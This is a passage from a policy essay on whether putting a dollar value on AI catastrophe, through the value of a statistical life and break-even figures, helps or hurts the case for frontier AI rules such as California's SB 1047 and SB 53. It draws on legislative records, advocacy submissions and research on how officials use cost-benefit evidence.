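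The next table applies the threshold to the disclosure law and licensing scheme from the discussion of effectiveness, using the same invented fractions and 1% risk of a million deaths.

| | Disclosure law | Licensing scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $100 million | $100 billion |
| Deaths from lost income | About 1 | About 1,300 |
| Expected lives saved | 60 | 810 |

The licensing scheme would cause more deaths than it prevented, though it had already failed the ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cause about 5,300 deaths, against the 181,500 lives they expect it to save. A $1 billion rule breaks even in lives if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 75,000. The argument that a rule's costs can cause deaths therefore matters most for rules that are costly and save few lives. The article is about a White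 House memo on how federal agencies use AI, and it notes that many AI regulations aren't meant to save lives.

Delaying medical progress could cause far more deaths than lost income would. At Jones's death rate of 1% a year, about 3.4 million Americans die annually. If AI would halve that rate, each month of delay would mean about 140,000 more deaths. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, a month of delay would mean about 2,800 more, which still exceeds the 1,000 expected deaths a rule would prevent by removing a tenth of a 1% risk of a million deaths. The gap would be smaller in years of life, because many of the people saved by better medicine would be old and have fewer years left than the average pandemic victim. All of these figures assume that the rule delays medical progress, and a rule that applied only to the largest general-purpose models might not.

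### Leaving out one side

An analyst can settle the result before doing any arithmetic by choosing which effects to count. Suppose a testing rule cuts the 1% risk of a million deaths by a tenth, a benefit worth $10 billion. Complying costs developers $100 million over ten years, and AI would add one percentage point to growth.

| What the analyst counts | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
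| Avoided disaster and compliance | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | Benefit is 100 times the cost |
| Compliance and a one-month delay | Nothing | $250.1 billion | Fails |
| All of them, with a one-month delay | $10 billion | $250.1 billion | Cost is 25 times the benefit |
| All of them, with a one-day delay | $10 billion | $8.3 billion | Passes narrowly |

The rule in the first row would pass even if the risk were 50 times smaller. In the second row, it would fail at any probability of disaster. Once the analyst counts everything, the answer depends on whether the rule delays AI by more than about 29 hours, and nobody has measured the delay. It also depends on the size of the disaster. If the 1% risk were of human extinction, the benefit would be $3.4 trillion, and the rule would be worth a delay of more than a year.

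Jones's 2025 model is close to the first row because it takes the growth from AI as given. By contrast, an industry study of California's SB 1047 counted only costs.

A cost-benefit comparison needs to assume the same future on both sides. Jones notes that the AI that would raise living standards most is also the most likely to be dangerous. Combining the Forecasting Research Institute's 1% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress with the modest growth expected under slow progress will make a rule look too good. Combining 10% growth with the 0.08% chance of catastrophe under slow progress will make it look too costly.

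## Do these numbers persuade legislators?

California's legislators passed two frontier AI bills by wide margins, and the Assembly committee that reviewed both argued for them without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe. The calculations of Jones, Shulman and Thornley seem to have played little part in the laws enacted so far.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on expert warnings when they analyzed SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. *SB 1047* (2024), their analysis for members, opens with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees that mentions human extinction. It also quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement ranking that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and a think tank's view that regulation will almost certainly come too late if governments wait for concrete harm. On cost, the staff replied that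 the bill covered only models with more than $100 million in computing costs and asked for tests that developers already claimed to run. The summary, the discussion of risks and the reasons for the amendments give no dollar value for avoiding a disaster. The bill's $500 million figure only defines which harms count. The Senate had already passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1.

Only the governor was left to persuade. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A price per life doesn't provide that analysis, because it only converts an estimate of risk into money, and Newsom was asking where the estimate would come from.

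His veto led to an expert working group and then to SB 53, the disclosure law now in force. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written in July, the staff based their argument on what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Early safeguards based on thin evidence may prove useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The staff supported a narrower bill and pointed to tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer, rather than comparing the expected costs of the two mistakes as an economist would. SB 53 had passed the Senate 37–0, and the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) lists votes of 12–0 and 10–0 in two Assembly committees.

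One amendment shows how little the value of a statistical life (VSL) mattered. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. At $10 million per death, the thresholds match. The committee's amendments cut the casualty threshold to 50 and left the damage threshold unchanged, and the staff's discussion gives no reason. The amendments also proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, with no estimate of their cost or how much risk they would remove. The working group had described incident reporting as a first step towards measuring the benefits and costs of regulation, so it expected these measurements to come after the law.

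New York's sponsors argued similarly. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that State Senator Andrew Gounardes compared unregulated AI to a car with no brakes. When the bill became law, the sponsors cited a report's warning that the opportunity to govern AI "may not remain open indefinitely", according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The brakes comparison is easy to grasp because everyone knows what happens without them, whereas legislators have no such experience of AI catastrophes.

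These are the arguments that staff and sponsors put in writing. They don't cover floor debates, private briefings or the proposals in Congress, and a dollar figure may have come up in any of those.

### The numbers that did reach Sacramento

Opponents of SB 1047 had a study full of dollar figures, all about what California might lose. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appears on a California Chamber of Commerce website and doesn't say who commissioned it, predicts that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave. It calls the loss "difficult" to quantify and instead lists what is at stake, including $27.4 billion of investment in Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023 and $1.86 billion in state income tax from research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, an industry so broad that many of its 111,259 workers have nothing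 to do with AI. The study also describes a rise in capital gains taxes from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is 132%. It puts no value on avoided harm, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether the bill was worthwhile.

Official estimates can be one-sided too, because they are meant to describe the effect on public budgets. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure for a commission to oversee frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties, and called the effect on tax revenue uncertain. If the cost were $50 million a year and each life were valued at $10 million, the commission would break even by cutting the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 200,000. Voters who read only the fiscal estimate would see the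 cost but no estimate of that benefit.

### How advocates ask for money

Two Australian campaigns show which arguments advocates chose when seeking public money. Both asked for a government AI safety institute rather than a legal duty on developers.

In January 2025 the advocacy group Good Ancestors asked the Australian Treasury for $8–50 million a year. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) mentions potentially catastrophic risks but puts no dollar value on them. Its main figures are about growth. AI could be worth $45–600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, and that value could differ by 156% between fast and slow adoption. Good Ancestors argues that because Australians worry about AI more than any other nation, with 69% concerned, an institute that earned their trust would speed adoption. It also expects the world market for AI assurance technology to reach $276 billion by 2030.

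It then points out that the money requested is only 0.001–0.1% of the yearly benefits. Nearly any budget looks small next to everything AI might bring, but the percentage is useful as a break-even figure. A $50 million institute would cover its cost if it raised yearly benefits by about a thousandth of the lowest estimate, $45 billion. Showing that it would do so requires evidence that the institute would increase trust and that trust would increase adoption, both of which are easier to study than the probability of extinction.

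Spending $50 million a year would also have looked cheap if the benefit had been counted in lives. At $10 million a life, it would pay for itself by preventing five expected deaths a year, which would cut each Australian's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 5.4 million. Good Ancestors evidently thought growth would appeal more to a treasury.

The Australian government announced an institute in November 2025 with $30 million over four years. That is $7.5 million a year, just under the bottom of the range Good Ancestors had requested in its submission. There is no evidence that the submission caused the decision, and Australia had already promised other countries that it would create or expand such an institute.

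Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, asked for much more the following April. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026) compares $100 million a year with a federal budget of $735 billion, of which it is about 0.014%. She notes that Britain's institute receives 16 times as much money as Australia's and has used its position to test Anthropic's Mythos model early. She discusses risks, including cyberattacks, scams and harm to children's mental health, but makes a business case for the spending, which she says could help Australia capture some of the $115 billion a year AI may add by 2030. She also warns that a government without technical expertise may resort to heavy-handed regulation. She is thus defending safety spending partly as a way to avoid strict rules, so a calculation that supports the institute can't simply be used to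 support licensing.

Neither campaign tested its message against a version that put a dollar value on catastrophe. We can infer from the campaigns' choices what experienced advocates expected to work, but this is weaker evidence than a vote or an experiment.

### Why a price might help

Governments already spend money to reduce small risks of death, and the VSL lets advocates ask them to treat AI risk the way they treat risks from roads and drinking water. Legislators don't have to accept a new moral theory. Jones's main calculation counts only Americans alive today, and most of the benefit Shulman and Thornley estimate goes to people already living.

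Concern for later generations has a weak position in the official method for cost-benefit analysis. LawAI (2023), a research group on law and AI, asked the White House budget office to include future generations among the groups that agencies consider when they study who gains and loses from a rule. The 2023 guidance was in draft at the time, and the Trump administration has since revoked it. An advocate whose case depends on benefits to future people therefore has to win an argument about method before arguing about AI.

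Opponents of regulation also argue in terms of costs and benefits. The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to quantify how AI rules affect market entry, competition and the country's technological position, and to intervene only when the benefits exceed the costs. If agencies follow that advice and nobody estimates the benefits, they will have only numbers that count against the rule. A rough break-even figure would at least have let supporters of SB 1047 answer the Encina study in the same terms.

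Numbers also make an argument easier to check. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, claims that virtually anything a government does to improve the odds of a good transition to powerful AI "will be cost-justified". A legislator who accepted that would have little reason to refuse any rule that helps at all. The earlier example used fractions instead of this general claim, and its invented licensing scheme cost about 12 times its benefit even though it reduced the risk. The fractions may be wrong, but the legislator can see which ones to question.

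### Why a price might backfire

If each American life is valued at $10 million, the death of every American would cost $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the country's yearly output. People have mocked such sums since Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. Legislators unused to figures this large may conclude that the method is flawed, and for large cuts in risk they would be partly right.

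In March 2025, the writer James Pethokoukis reviewed a paper in which Growiec and Prettner find that a planner should refuse transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis (2025) took the paper as proof that some people who talk calmly about safety and guardrails want to end AI development: "Full stop. Shut it down. Move on." He was struck by the finding that even a less cautious society would give up over 90% of its consumption to prevent extinction by AI. He objected that the conclusions depend entirely on assumptions about risk and future value that nobody can prove, and that Growiec and Prettner are too dismissive of dangers AI might help with, such as pandemics and climate change.

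He had better grounds for his complaint about the assumptions than he gave, because the paper's very low tolerance for risk depends largely on the scale it uses for well-being. But that criticism is technical, and a reader who rejects a conclusion as extreme is unlikely to look for the faulty assumption behind it.

Pethokoukis still thought the paper's most practical use was to support some increase in safety research, and he suggested that a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be warranted. In the same newsletter, he described Jones's figures, from 1% to 16% of GDP, without attacking them. So the size of the request may matter more than whether the case puts a dollar value on catastrophe. But the views of one commentator who favours rapid growth are weak evidence of what persuades legislators.

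Opponents can also easily attack a disputed probability. Pethokoukis's newsletter reproduces estimates of doom from 0% to almost 100% and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". For someone who agrees with Andreessen, preventing that outcome has zero benefit at any VSL. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may cause harm but reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, so a calculation that begins with one can lose readers who might have supported the rule for other reasons. A bill about cyberattacks could lose votes this way even though the case for it doesn't depend on extinction risk.

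Opponents can also ask for numbers to delay a rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that imprecise calls for more evidence could "muddy the waters" and block action. The paper concerns evidence in general, but the risk of delay seems greater with dollar estimates. If supporters agree that a rule must pass a cost-benefit test, an opponent can keep asking for a reliable probability of catastrophe, knowing that nobody can produce one.

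A price per life also lets legislators compare the spending with cheaper ways to save lives. Some charities in poor countries prevent a death for around $5,000, one two-thousandth of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. A legislator could reasonably ask why the money shouldn't go there. Governments usually answer that they owe more to their own citizens, but the argument then depends on a moral choice again.

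### Do officials act on this kind of evidence?

Economic analysis has had little effect on regulation even where agencies must produce it. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that it rarely, if ever, dictated an agency's decision and occasionally affected an important part of one, but more often changed smaller details. Caroline Cecot and Hahn (2020) looked at 167 economically significant federal rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 (22%) had numbers for at least some costs and some benefits.

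Those findings probably overstate how much a calculation would influence a legislature. Agencies have to satisfy their own economists and the reviewers who read their work, and state senators don't. But most of the agencies' rules concern long-standing subjects on which officials already have firm views. AI is newer, so an estimate might have more effect on opinions about it.

In some experiments, evidence has changed what officials do. Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini (2021) ran experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. When they told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The letters are cheap, and other governments had already measured how well they work. Frontier AI rules have no such track record, so the result applies mainly to small duties that could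 draw on practices tested elsewhere.

Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell (2024) studied something closer to cost-benefit analysis by asking US federal officials how much they valued programmes of different sizes. The officials' valuations rose much less than proportionally with a programme's impact, such as the number of people it reached. They were more sensitive to impact when they could compare two programmes side by side or saw the cost per person. An advocate might therefore do better to cite three cents per American, the cost of the hypothetical $10 million disclosure law, than a total in trillions. But Toma and Bell told the officials what each programme's effects were, whereas the effect of an AI rule is in dispute.

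The public has similar trouble with large numbers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people valued aid that would save 4,500 refugees' lives more highly when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000.

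If legislators react in the same way, they may respond almost identically to a million deaths and 340 million, although preventing the second is 340 times as beneficial. They may also see little value in a programme that lowers a risk from 1.85% to 1.75%, which is Shulman and Thornley's cautious case and would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Multiplying by a VSL corrects for this in the calculation, because every life adds the same amount. But the total is another very large number, and people may be no better at grasping the difference between $340 billion and $17 trillion.

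None of these experiments concerned AI, and two of the four tested members of the public instead of officials. The results support advice about presentation, such as giving costs per person and comparing a rule with a familiar one. They don't show whether adding a dollar value to a frontier AI bill would win or lose votes.

### Could cost-benefit review stop a federal rule?

The calculation might matter after Congress has told a federal agency to regulate frontier AI, because a bad result could in principle stop the rule inside the agency, at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) or in court. In 2024 the risk looked small at OIRA and in the courts, but some of the reasons for that have since changed.

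Agency staff often write the analysis after they have chosen the rule. Cecot and Hahn found that some analyses had no influence for that reason. A weak number from its economists would probably not lead an agency to abandon an AI rule it wanted, but lobbyists or other departments could use that number to press for changes.

OIRA normally reviews a major rule twice, before the agency proposes it and before it becomes final. According to Susan Dudley, the former OIRA head, agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during review and OIRA returns fewer than 1%. OIRA was stricter in 2001, when under John Graham it returned 14 rules with public letters explaining what was wrong with them or their analyses, but it returned four the next year. It has only about 50 staff, and it usually gives way when the president wants a rule. Bridget Dooling, who has written about her time at OIRA, says the staff call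 this "getting rolled".

OIRA more often uses its power to soften a rule, and a detailed calculation can then work against the agency that made it. If an agency offers four pages of general discussion, OIRA has little basis to argue that a weaker rule would do nearly as well. If the agency estimates the benefit of testing at each level of strictness, OIRA can point to the level where the extra cost exceeds the extra benefit. A good analysis is meant to allow this, but if the probabilities are invented, OIRA could use it to weaken a rule based on a guess.

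Courts have tolerated missing numbers more than many advocates might expect. Judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", but they decide few cases on the substance of a cost-benefit analysis. In a 2013 case, investment companies complained that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, had not put a figure on how much its data collection would help prevent financial crises. The appeals court replied that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". A disclosure duty for AI developers is a close parallel, since it would also collect information in the hope of preventing a rare disaster.

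Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, argued in a 2018 book that a rule costing $600 million to reduce the risk of a financial crisis should survive even without a break-even analysis, though he thought the agency would be wise to include one. An agency that does choose numbers has to defend them, and Sunstein expected one that valued a life at $1 million or $30 million to face a heavy burden of justification. The safest course in court may therefore be to explain carefully why the probability can't be known, and to provide a standard value of a statistical life and a break-even figure.

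Since then, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* has ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Judges may now also defer less when deciding whether an agency's analysis is arbitrary, though that is a separate legal question. An AI rule would be especially vulnerable to challenge because its authority would probably rest on a new statute that no court had interpreted.

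The change in the White House seems more important. President Trump's January 2025 order restoring the 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. A milder version in his first term, which called for two repeals instead of ten, had a modest effect. When the Government Accountability Office asked five agencies about it, three said they had not needed to postpone rules already under way, though the Coast Guard gave lower priority to 13 projects.

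Under an offset requirement, only a rule's costs count, not its benefits. To impose the $10 million disclosure duty, an agency would have to find $10 million a year in savings from older rules, whether the duty was meant to prevent a $1 billion cyberattack or the death of everyone in the country.
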